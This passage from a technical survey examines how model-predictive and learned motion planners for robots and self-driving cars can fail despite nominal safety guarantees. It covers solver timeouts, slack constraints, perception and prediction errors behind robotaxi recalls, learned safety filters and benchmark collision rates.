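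The method required a moderate amount of computation. The number of constraints grows with the length of the simulated backup and the number of safety limits. Adding two walls to the quadrotor's height limit raised the number of constraints from 110 to 312 and the time per decision on a graphics processor from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. Training the quadrotor's main policy took 13 to 14 hours.

### When a plan exists but the solver misses it

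Recursive feasibility guarantees that a permitted plan exists, but the solver still has to find one before the next action is due. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, mostly from the truck automation company Torc Robotics, timed 28,131 solves in simulated traffic for *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). The planner had to replan every 100 milliseconds. Half the solves finished within about 28 milliseconds, but the slowest took 5.74 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s would travel about 115 m. The slowest solves were concentrated in the hardest scenes, where the car most needs a new plan.

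The team then stopped the solver after 90 milliseconds and used its best answer so far. This happened in 11.9% of solves. An unfinished answer may not satisfy the constraints, including the model of how the car moves. In a separate run with 1,102 such answers, the median mismatch with the model was below a millimetre, but in the worst case the planned position after a tenth of a second was 15.5 m from where the planned steering and acceleration would have taken the car.

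The planner now takes only the steering and acceleration from an unfinished plan and uses the vehicle model to compute the resulting motion. This motion is physically possible, but the solver checked the other constraints at the physically impossible position in the unfinished plan. Under the definitions used here, executing an unfinished plan without checking it again violates the second premise.

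Solvers for nonconvex problems can fail even with time to spare. A local solver improves one initial guess step by step, so it may get stuck trying to pass an obstacle on a blocked side while the other side is open. In *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles*, Emam and Gerdts (2025) tested several versions of MPC on a simulated road with an obstacle on each side. The plain version failed at the first difficult turn. Another version first solved the problem without the obstacles, then introduced them gradually over 20 stages, starting each stage from the previous solution. It drove through smoothly and averaged 24 milliseconds per solve, compared with 14 for the plain version. Since the road was passable, at least part of the plain version's difficulty was in the search.

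A solver's failure report often doesn't show whether no permitted plan existed or the solver failed to find one. Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Elastic ODYN* that proving a problem has no solution takes a lot of computation and is numerically fragile, and that simpler tests often stall on difficult problems. A planner therefore has to respond safely without knowing which kind of failure occurred.

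Even a successful solve satisfies the constraints only to within a numerical tolerance, and the physical size of the violation this allows depends on how the engineer wrote the constraint. Hajieghrary and colleagues, for example, write collision avoidance as a constraint on squared distance. An error of 0.01 m² amounts to 2.5 mm if the required distance is 2 m, but about 10 mm if it is 0.5 m. To allow for the tolerance, Emam and Gerdts give the solver slightly stricter constraints and then check its answer against the real ones.

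A learned cost can make these failures more likely, even if the constraints stay the same, by making the problem ill-conditioned, which means the cost is much steeper in some directions than in others. For the cost a·x² + y², gradient descent with the best fixed step size takes about 115 steps to reduce the error tenfold if a = 100, and about 11,500 if a = 10,000. A network that raises one weight a hundredfold could therefore make a solver that usually finishes quickly run out of time.

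How serious this is depends on the solver. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* found that the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a fast method built from simple repeated steps, can converge very slowly when slack penalties are large. Solvers that also use the curvature of the cost are less affected. In tests for *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), one such solver, IPOPT, never failed with weights as large as 10^8 and needed about the usual number of iterations.

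Papatheodorou and colleagues add that MPC problems become more ill-conditioned as the horizon grows, so using a longer horizon instead of a terminal condition has a numerical drawback. They also warn that training can push a learned cost matrix out of the range where the problem is convex. The cost may then fall without limit in some direction, leaving no best plan to return. Adding a small fixed term to the cost prevents the mild cases, and strict bounds on the network's output, like those of Wu and colleagues, prevent the rest.

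### What the planner does after a failure

The robot still needs an action when the solver returns nothing. The simplest choice is to apply no input, which for a moving car means driving on. In one closed-loop test in *Scalable Deep Unfolding of Conic Optimizers* (2026), all three solvers failed within the first few steps. Two of them returned nothing usable, so the controller applied zero input, and the system then exceeded its state limits on four steps.

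Continuing with the last good plan is better. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) does this whenever its optimization problem has no solution. As long as the model and the predictions hold, the rest of the old plan satisfies every constraint, but that plan eventually ends. The car that planned to drive on from 30 m would reach the end of its plan 10 m from the truck, still at 20 m/s. If the plan meets the terminal condition, the car can follow it to the end and then brake, so a timeout only worsens performance. The terminal condition therefore protects against solver failures as well as running out of permitted plans.

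An emergency stop works under similar conditions. The path must be clear for the whole stopping distance, and standing still must be safe, which it may not be on a motorway or for a drone in flight. The vehicle must also brake as hard as the terminal condition assumes. Hajieghrary and colleagues fall back on gentle braking, which they needed in 0.58% of solves when the solver had no time limit. If gentle means 3 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 67 m to stop, compared with 40 m under full braking, so a terminal condition based on full braking would not guarantee that it can stop in time. Stopping is easier for robots on a grid, since they can all wait in place.

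Emam and Gerdts compute a stopping trajectory in parallel with the main plan. On the road with two obstacles, this version finished by braking repeatedly until the main solver recovered. A version that reused part of the previous plan got past both turns but failed at a narrow section. The stopping trajectory comes from an optimization problem with the same obstacle constraints, and that problem has no solution when a car is 30 m from the truck and moving at 20 m/s. In that case the stopping trajectory can't guarantee safety, although Emam and Gerdts describe it as doing so.

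### How slack makes every problem solvable

Designers can also add slack to the collision constraint so that the solver always has an answer, but this makes the constraint soft again. For the car at 20 m/s and 10 m from the truck, a planner with slack can return full braking along with a planned violation of 7.5 m. This is much more useful than no answer, because braking at least reduces the impact. But the solver chooses full braking only if the penalty on the violation outweighs any reduction in cost from driving faster.

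*Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2026) proves that a method for tuning MPC by gradient descent converges even though the machine's dynamics are initially unknown. The MPC keeps hard limits on the inputs but allows unlimited slack in every state constraint, so the problem has a solution for any parameters training might produce. The one-line proof still holds for this planner, but the feasible set now includes every plan that respects the input limits, so the proof no longer rules out a collision.

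The training objective treats the state constraints in the same way. It adds a penalty proportional to how far the machine strays outside them and averages the total over random disturbances. Zuliani and colleagues say that the resulting design satisfies state constraints "on average". One violation of 1 m in a hundred runs adds as much to this penalty as a violation of 1 cm in every run, although only the first might be a crash. The convergence theorem shows that training approaches a point where small changes in the parameters no longer improve this penalized average, but violations may remain there. Zuliani and colleagues leave safety to separate work.

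Their formulation also lets the tuned parameters set the penalty on slack. If training can lower this penalty, it may favor parameters that permit violations in order to improve the rest of the objective. Hartmann and Naghizadeh try to prevent this by making the network's tracking weights at each predicted moment add up to one, so that a fixed slack penalty should stay above the Lagrange multipliers. They say it does in practice but do not prove it. The network can also scale the tracking cost and the slack penalty together at each moment, by a factor between 0.25 and 1.75. It could therefore penalize a violation lightly early in the plan and weight tracking heavily later, in which case a plan that accepts the violation might have a lower total cost.

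With slack, recursive feasibility guarantees that the solver always returns a plan, but not that the plan is safe. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proves that its problem stays solvable under every disturbance, "potentially with a non-zero slack variable". Its guarantee of a safe plan, one that needs no slack, holds only when the prediction error stays within a learned bound, which happens with high probability.

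Engineers often accept the trade because hard constraints fail too often on real machines. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) added slack to the collision constraints before testing on real robots, because noise and model errors could leave the planner without a solution. It slightly increased the required distance between robots to compensate, and the planned trajectories were collision-free. Unlike the slack in AC-SMPC, this slack has no cap, so it could exceed the extra distance.

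Hajieghrary and colleagues chose quadratic penalties because they made the solver more reliable, even though they penalize small violations very little. Their planner used slack on its collision constraint in about 2.5% of steps. It records the violations at every step, so engineers can at least see when it has sacrificed safety for another objective.

Solving the problem in two stages prevents the solver from accepting a larger violation to lower the learned cost. The first stage ignores the learned cost and finds the smallest possible violation. The second minimizes the learned cost among plans that violate the constraints no more than that. If a permitted plan exists, the smallest violation is zero and the constraints are effectively hard. If none exists, as for the car 10 m from the truck, the first stage selects full braking and the learned cost has no effect.

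This takes at least two solves per step, and Hajieghrary and colleagues rejected such a sequence as too slow for their planner. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* tests a compromise that normally solves one weighted problem and runs the full sequence only when a monitor triggers it. The monitor checks only approximately whether the weights still enforce the intended priorities, so it can miss cases that need the full sequence.

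## Whether the written constraint matches the world

If the solver returns a plan on time and without slack, that plan keeps the modeled robot away from the modeled obstacles. Keeping the real robot clear also depends on the fourth and fifth premises, that every plan in F is safe in the world and that the robot carries out the plan as computed.

### Missing and misplaced objects

The solver has a collision constraint only for objects that the perception software reports. If the software misses a chain across a driveway, a plan that drives straight through it is in the feasible set F.

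Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 robotaxis after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). US regulators had cited seven collisions and Waymo reported nine more, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or responded to the detection, so perception may not explain all of them.

Smoke and people blocking the view have similar effects. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 robotaxis whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (November 2026) describes a collision in which a robotaxi followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer.

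Software can also detect an object but map it in the wrong place. Suppose the planner keeps 0.5 m away from a post, but the post is 0.6 m closer to the robot's path than the map shows. A plan can then satisfy the constraint and still hit the post.

Trained networks usually detect the obstacles. Even if a designer keeps the cost network out of the constraints, the constraints still depend on the perception network, whose output sets the obstacle positions in g. The one-line proof covers errors in the learned cost but not errors in learned perception.

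### Wrong predictions

The solver needs a moving obstacle's position at every future step, so it depends on a prediction. On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise explains in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car had seen both sections of the bus before the rear section hid the front one. The bus was slowing down, but the software assumed that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

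A crash in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025 had a similar cause. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), a passenger car approached slowly from the side, and the Zoox robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would continue. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid a collision. Zoox says in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* that above 40 mph its vehicle may make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other vehicle will do. A planner that keeps a larger distance when predictions are uncertain would not have done so here, because the wrong prediction was made with confidence.

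Neither company says whether its planner treats collision avoidance as a hard constraint, but a hard constraint would not have been enough. The solver would have kept the car away from the bus's predicted position, and because the bus was predicted to keep moving, the car could have braked late and still satisfied the constraint.

### Shapes, dynamics and delays

Planners often replace a vehicle's outline with circles because distances between circles are easy to compute. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a single circle that covers every corner has a radius of 2.42 m. The planner would then reject any gap narrower than 4.85 m, including most traffic lanes. A circle as wide as the car fits the lane but leaves 1.35 m uncovered at each end. Three circles in a row cover the whole car and need a gap of only 2.34 m, but they triple the number of constraints the solver must check. In tests by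 Wu and colleagues, the robot collided when its outline was too small and failed to arrive when it was too large.

The motion model can be wrong too. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in the training data. Suppose such a car plans to stop after 4 m, with an obstacle 5 m ahead. If it actually travels 6 m, it hits the obstacle even though its plan was safe in the model.

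Delays have a similar effect. The top speed in Wu and colleagues' simulations was 2.2 m/s. At that speed, a robot would travel 41 cm during an average update of their real controller, more than seven times their planner's smallest clearance in the simulated comparison. A planner can allow for the delay by planning from where it expects the robot to be when the solver finishes, but that prediction can also be wrong.

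On a grid, a delay can turn a valid joint plan into a collision. If a wheel slips and the robot in front falls one step behind, the robot following it drives into an occupied cell. The planner can require every cell to stay empty for k steps after a robot leaves. This prevents collisions from delays of up to k steps, but it spaces the robots out and lowers throughput.

### What happens between two checks

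MPC usually checks constraints only at the predicted time steps. With 0.2-second steps, a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 4 m between checks. If the planner tracks only the car's centre, it can place the centre 2 m before a chain at one check and 2 m past it at the next. Both positions satisfy the constraint, although the planned path goes through the chain.

Checking the car's full outline helps. At 20 m/s, successive outlines of a 4.5 m car overlap by half a metre, so the chain falls inside at least one of them. Above 22.5 m/s, the outlines have gaps between them, and the planner can miss the chain again. A turning car can also clip the corner of an obstacle between checks at much lower speeds.

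Shorter steps reduce the problem but make the solver's task larger. Another remedy uses separating lines like those of Wu and colleagues. If a robot is on the safe side of the same line at two successive checks and moves straight between them without rotating, it stays on the safe side throughout. If its acceleration is at most 5 m/s² and the checks are 0.2 s apart, its path can deviate from the straight one by at most 5 × 0.2²/8 = 0.025 m, so an extra margin of that size is enough. Rotation requires a larger margin. The planner of Wu and colleagues would have to apply each line at two successive checks instead of one for this argument to hold.

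### Why a better search can find worse plans

Optimization tends to make such errors matter more, partly because the best plan often lies exactly at a limit. In the earlier example, the robot stopped at the limit of 8 because its cost was lowest at 10. If the true limit is equally likely to be slightly above or below 8, the robot goes past it half the time. A robot that stopped at 6 would stay within the limit either way.

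The other reason is that the solver selects the lowest-cost plan that the model rates as safe. Suppose the model wrongly rates 1% of unsafe plans as safe, and the solver considers 300 unsafe shortcuts that all have a lower cost than the best safe plan. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut passes is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the solver will then choose an unsafe plan. The learned cost affects this too, since it determines which unsafe plans have a lower cost than the best safe one.

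*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect with world models, networks that predict how a scene changes in response to actions. The tested models predict a latent state, a compressed numerical description of the camera image. The planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, sampled new ones around those, and repeated this 30 times.

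In 148 problems where an agent had to get through a door in a wall, the plan reached the goal 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. Seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point in the search.

On the wall task, Tian and colleagues traced the failures to a mistake in the training data. The agent moved twice as far in the images as in the recorded positions, and the trained model predicted only half the distance an action would move it. The search then found plans with oversized actions that reached the goal only in the model. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

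The model's predicted cost separated failed plans from successful ones barely better than chance. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on the wall task. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the planner still failed on 16% of the problems it had previously solved, because actions within that range could still form a sequence that the model mispredicted.

Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions did not match the inferred ones. This raised success on the wall task to 76% without correcting the data. However, the penalty is soft, and it lowered success on some tasks where the original planner had worked well.

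These experiments tested whether plans reached a goal, not whether they broke a constraint, and they used models whose dynamics were entirely learned. A hand-written model with a small, known error gives the solver less to exploit. But the selection effect occurs whether the error is in a cost or a constraint, and replanning helps less with constraints because an agent can try again after missing a goal but can't undo a collision.

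Other researchers have tried to keep the search where the model is accurate. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes running the planner's action sequences in a simulator and adding the true results to the training data. The planner in *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions near those of an existing policy. Its developers say this reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors.

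### Margins and tubes for bounded errors

The standard reply to small errors is a safety margin. Its size can be calculated if the errors have a known bound. Let e(k) be the difference between the real and planned position at step k, and suppose a feedback controller removes part of it at every step, so that

e(k+1) = λe(k) + w(k), with |w(k)| ≤ W and 0 ≤ λ < 1.

Wind, wheel slip or an imperfect model can add new error to the robot's position at each step. If this new error is at most W and feedback leaves a fraction λ < 1 of the existing error, a robot that starts at its planned position will never be more than W(1 + λ + λ² + …) = W/(1 − λ) away from it. With W = 0.1 m and feedback that removes half the error each step, the robot stays within 0.2 m of its planned position. Without feedback, the error could reach 2 m after 20 steps.

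The band of possible positions around the plan is called a tube. The solver plans the middle of the tube and requires the entire tube to satisfy the constraints, so a limit of x ≤ 8 becomes x ≤ 7.8 for the middle. The real robot then stays at or below 8 whatever the learned cost, as long as the errors stay within the bound.

This assumes that W is an upper bound even when errors in measuring the robot's position are included, and that the motors have enough power left for the corrections. In this example, the feedback may need to move the robot by up to 0.1 m per step, so the planner can't use that part of the motors' range.

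Margins reduce the space the robot can use. A robot 0.6 m wide in a corridor 1 m wide has 0.2 m on each side, so a tube of 0.2 m permits only the line down the middle. If an engineer raises W from 0.1 to 0.11 m to be careful, no path through the corridor is permitted. Margins also don't help with a chain that the sensors missed, because they only keep the robot away from objects on the map.

### Chance constraints for errors without a bound

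When an error has no useful bound, a chance constraint can require the probability of a collision to be at most δ instead of zero. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (Zhi, 2023) used such constraints for a robot in a crowd, with a learned probability distribution over each pedestrian's future path.

Suppose the error in a person's predicted position along one dimension follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and contact occurs if the person is too far to one side. An extra distance of 0.82 m limits the risk of contact to 5%, 1.16 m to 1%, and 1.55 m to 0.1%. The planner can therefore still move if large errors are rare enough.

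The result depends on the distribution being right. If the true standard deviation is 1 m, the distance of 1.16 m gives a risk of about 12% instead of 1%. Zoox's confident but wrong prediction is the same kind of error.

A 1% risk at each of 20 checks in a plan could add up to as much as 20% over the whole plan. Without further assumptions, keeping the total to 1% requires a limit of 0.05% per check, which takes an extra distance of 1.65 m. The robot also replans several times a second, and the risks keep adding up over the whole trip.

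### Reachable sets and the robot that stops

A planner doesn't need to predict what people will do if it considers everything they could do. A person's reachable set at time t contains every position the person could reach by then, given a top speed. If the robot avoids the entire set at every step, it doesn't matter which way the person goes. This assumes only that the estimate of the person's position is correct and that the assumed top speed is at least as high as the person's actual top speed.

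These sets grow quickly. At a top speed of 3 m/s, a person could be anywhere within 6 m after two seconds. Someone standing 2 m from the edge of a car's path could enter it after 0.67 seconds. The car is 4.5 m long and can brake or accelerate at up to 5 m/s². To be safe whatever the person does, the car must always be able either to stop before reaching the person or to get completely past within 0.67 seconds.

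Once a car moving at speed v can no longer stop, it still has to cover almost v²/10 plus its own length to get past. With full acceleration, it covers 0.67v + 1.1 m in the time available. It would need

v²/10 + 4.5 ≤ 0.67v + 1.1,

which isn't true at any speed. The car therefore has to stop and wait until the person walks away. With these numbers, it can pass only people who are at least about 2.8 m from its path, and then only at around 17 km/h.

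In the freezing robot problem, every path looks unsafe, so the robot stops, even though people would probably have let it through. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that repeated waiting can cause deadlock or lead other road users to behave less predictably. For a turn with a blocked view, one alternative it describes is to creep forward until the car can see more.

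Engineers can also shrink the set by assuming that people don't run into the road in front of a moving car. The car can then make progress, but the guarantee no longer covers a person who runs into the road.

### When the constraint itself is learned

Some hazards are hard to write as inequalities. An engineer can require that two outlines not overlap, but defining when a vase is about to tip over from camera pixels is much harder. Researchers therefore train networks on examples of safe and failed runs and use the trained network as the constraint. This is often a latent safety filter, which checks each proposed action in the latent state of a world model and replaces the action if it looks dangerous.

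In Cao and Bansal's filter, a learned value V(z) estimates how close the robot will come to failure from latent state z if it acts as safely as it can. A negative V is supposed to mean that failure is unavoidable. The world model predicts the next state under the proposed action, and a learned safety policy takes over if V at that state is at or below a threshold. The first premise fails because a network defines which actions are allowed. An error in the world model can also produce an error in V.

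Cao and Bansal adapt the filter to such errors as follows:

1. After each step, the software compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one it infers from the new camera image.
2. From recent differences, it calculates a radius that should contain the next error most of the time. If too many errors fall outside the radius, it makes the radius larger, up to a fixed maximum.
3. It searches for the lowest value of V within that radius of the next predicted state and uses this value to decide whether to step in.

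In the test with the slippery zone, the radius grew as soon as the car started moving too fast, and the safety policy steered the car away from the obstacle. Filters from earlier work let the car crash. One of these filters looked for disagreement among several networks, but the networks all predicted nearly the same wrong motion.

The team also tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded successes and failures in 480 runs. When the world model received images ten frames (about two-thirds of a second) old, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. It took about 40 milliseconds per decision, compared with 17 to 18 for the others.

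Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, assuming that new runs resemble the calibration runs. With their settings for the real arm, there is a 75% chance that the share of steps where the error exceeds the radius is at most 45% plus 17 divided by the number of steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that limit is 56%. Even when the error is within the radius, V may be wrong. Cao and Bansal say that the method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal safety guarantee.

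*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the constraint while the robot is in use. The user supplies an image of something to avoid, such as objects in a certain part of a table, and the filter keeps the robot away from states that resemble it. Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold so that the system recognizes a chosen share of failures. But this guarantee covers only the similarity measure, while the filter acts on a learned value function. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to both and assume the difference is small.

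### How much safe motion a learned filter blocks

A low rate of missed hazards means little by itself, because a filter that rejects every action never accepts a dangerous one. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) calibrated three filters to accept at most about 2% of hazardous actions, then compared them. A simulated ball had to roll through a maze with a randomly placed block, and it braked whenever the filter rejected an action.

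The first filter used the latent state of a world model trained without safety labels. The second used a world model trained partly on those labels. The third had its own image encoder, trained only on the labels. For comparison, the table includes a filter that received the block's true position from the simulator. "Stuck" means that the ball reached neither the goal nor an obstacle within 60 actions.

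| Filter input | Safe actions rejected | Block hazards accepted | Stuck | Reached the goal | Hit a wall or the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| True state | 26% | – | 22% | 74% | 3% |
| World model | 30% | 15% | 61% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 68% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 22% | 72% | 7% |

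All three learned filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's latent state did not retain it. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, while the third distinguished them in 86% of pairs. A guarantee about the average hazard can hold even when a filter completely fails to detect one kind. Ma and colleagues similarly argue that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model does not represent.

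The results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The third filter used a slightly more cautious classifier in the maze runs than in the tests of individual actions. The 2% limit also depends on new hazards resembling those in the calibration data, which came from random actions. A planner does not choose its actions at random, and Mootz and colleagues leave that case to future work.

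The difference would matter even more if a solver used the filter as a constraint. Suppose 100 hazardous plans have lower objective values than the best safe plan, and the filter wrongly accepts 2% of such plans. If its errors are independent, at least one hazardous plan passes 87% of the time. A filter that works well for checking one proposed action can therefore be a poor constraint for a solver. Keeping the hand-written collision constraints alongside the learned one limits the harm from the filter's errors.

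### What "guaranteed" means for a real robot

A robot among stationary obstacles is guaranteed not to touch anything, whatever the learned cost is, if the required clearance is greater than a + b + c. Here a is the largest error in any obstacle's mapped position, b is the farthest the robot strays from its plan, and c is the farthest its motion between checks strays from what the planner checked. The guarantee also assumes that every obstacle is on the map and that the planner's outline covers the whole robot. With errors of 3, 5 and 2.5 cm, the planner has to keep more than 10.5 cm away. If obstacles move, the guarantee also requires them to stay inside their predicted regions, and it is only probabilistic if those regions are.

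Software can monitor some of these conditions while the robot is moving. Ma and colleagues propose checking whether observations are recent, whether the model still applies, and whether a backup action is available. Software can also measure how far the robot has strayed from its plan and stop the robot if that distance approaches b. Such measurements cannot detect an object that every sensor has missed.

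The learned cost can also affect whether the conditions hold, even though it does not appear in them. An engineer might measure a tracking error of at most 5 cm while the robot drives at 1 m/s. If the network is retrained and the solver then chooses plans at 2 m/s, the error may be larger and the old margin too small. To keep the guarantee independent of the network, the engineer also has to enforce the test conditions as hard constraints, such as a speed limit of 1 m/s.

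## Planners that learn the whole decision, and checks added after them

In a purely learned planner, a trained model outputs the action or trajectory directly, and no solver enforces constraints. Engineers can train the model to avoid collisions and measure how often it fails, but neither step limits what it may do in a new situation. A check placed between the model and the motors can impose such limits, and some of these checks are mathematically the same as a solver with a learned cost.

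### Why training alone gives no hard guarantee

The simplest training method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks a limit. As with penalties in a solver's cost, the network may learn to break a limit when the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a budget. It looks for a policy, a rule that maps states to actions, that solves

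maximize E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d,

where the cost counts violations and E is the average over runs. If a collision costs 1 and d = 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. Many methods enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below. Setting d = 0 would rule out collisions on paper, but the algorithm can only estimate the average from a limited number of runs. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, add that these methods may have to break the constraints in order to learn a safe policy, which makes them unsuitable for training on a real robot.

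Yun and colleagues compared several methods in the two simulations described earlier, a vehicle in a lane and a quadrotor under a height limit. In both, a network can earn more reward by following the reference path past the limit. They trained ten networks with each method and ran each network for 1,000 episodes. The last three methods in the table include a check on the network's output.

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Height: safe episodes | Height: position error |
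|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Constrained, SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained, CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Switch to a backup policy | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2-RL (projection) | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

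With both constrained methods, the worst of the ten networks broke the limit in every episode. The high penalty was much safer, but in the lane its error was twice that of PS2-RL. The quadrotor still crossed the height limit in about one episode in a thousand, though never by more than 4 mm.

### What a clean test record shows

The high-penalty networks completed 10,000 lane-keeping episodes without a violation, but this is evidence about a rate, not a guarantee. If a planner fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

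p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. For small n, the approximation is slightly too high. With 20 clean trials, it gives 15%, while the exact limit is about 14%. With 1,000, both give 0.3%. The 0.3% limit applies to each high-penalty network, because the 10,000 episodes were divided among ten of them.

Showing that a planner collides in fewer than one trip in a million would take about three million trips without a collision. Strictly, the count starts again whenever someone retrains the network. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble actual use, so a million trips in clear weather provide little evidence about how often the planner would collide in smoke.

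### Collision rates in current driving tests

Many researchers test driving planners in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded city traffic. Its Val14 test has 1,118 scenarios. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) reports that Diffusion Planner, a purely learned planner, collided in 68 of them, which it describes as roughly 7%.

In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) counted 25 at-fault collisions each for two of the best planners, PDM-Closed (rule-based) and FlowDrive\* (learned, with rules added afterwards). Their own system, which chooses between these two planners and checks both, had 16, or 1.4%. They inspected all 16 and found that ten were unavoidable, for example because the scenario began just before a crash or because an object in the recording did not exist. The other vehicle was to blame in two more. The remaining four came from noisy perception and a crude forecast that all other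 vehicles keep their current velocity.

Learned planners have also caught up with rule-based planners on nuPlan's overall score, which combines collisions with progress, comfort and other measures. GIGAFLOW, a network trained entirely by driving against copies of itself, scores 93.8 when traffic reacts to the tested car, compared with 92.1 for PDM-Closed and 94.2 for Mosaic.

Those planners receive the true positions of other road users. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) instead tested planners on imperfect perception. It used the perception of UniAD, a driving model trained end to end, from camera images to the planned path. Look replaced UniAD's planner with sixteen textbook ones and ran them all in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator.

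UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of 436 scenarios. The best textbook planner searches for a path around stationary obstacles, optimizes the motion from several initial guesses, and returns the lowest-cost collision-free result. It completed the route in 31 of those 182 scenarios, so the learned planner, not the perception, was responsible for those 31 crashes. In another 131 of the 182, the textbook planner also hit a car.

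| Test | Planner | Type | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan Val14, 1,118 scenarios | Diffusion Planner | Learned | 68 |
| | FlowDrive\* | Learned, then rules | 25 at fault |
| | PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 25 at fault |
| | Mosaic | Both, with a shared check | 16 at fault |
| HUGSIM, 80 scenarios with a stationary car | UniAD | Learned, then a correction | 31 |
| | Best textbook planner | Search and optimization | 13 |

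Seven of the sixteen textbook planners scored lower than UniAD's own planner, mostly because they drove slowly and covered less distance. When other cars steered towards the tested car, even the best textbook planner brought no improvement, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. UniAD also dates from 2023, and a learned model from 2026, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 out of 100 on the same scenarios, compared with 41.8 for the best textbook planner and 32.0 for UniAD.

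The simulated traffic also affects the results. In nuPlan, reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule for following the car ahead, and PDM-Closed extends the same rule. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces these vehicles with learned ones that behave more like recorded drivers. On a set of hard scenarios, this lowered one learned planner's collision rate from 2.33% to 1.45% with no change to the planner. Peng and colleagues conclude that more realistic traffic shows the advantages of learned planners more clearly.

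CNews' *В МФТИ в 10 раз повысили «смелость» складских роботов* describes SG-Safe, a learned robot navigation method from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. SG-Safe reached its goal in 90% of simulated runs and collided in 3%. According to the article, it decides at least ten times faster than methods that plan a route as they go, but does not yet give a formal safety guarantee.

### Rejecting a plan and falling back

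The simplest check accepts or rejects a whole plan. At each step, Mosaic does the following:

1. PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each propose a trajectory.
2. A verifier rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds, if other vehicles keep their current velocity.
3. A hand-written score selects the better of the remaining trajectories.
4. If none remain, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s². The verifier does not check this emergency stop.

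The system had 16 at-fault collisions with the verifier and 40 without it. With the verifier, it had to make an emergency stop in only 0.12% of steps, because at least one of the two proposals usually passed.

Both planners already had a check of this kind, but it worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². The stronger braking matters because of the two-second window. If a car moving at speed v would hit a stationary object in two seconds, the object is 2v away, and the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop when braking at rate b. It can stop in time if v ≤ 4b, which is 32 m/s with the stronger braking and about 16 m/s with the weaker. Stopping in the lane may not help against an oncoming car at either rate.

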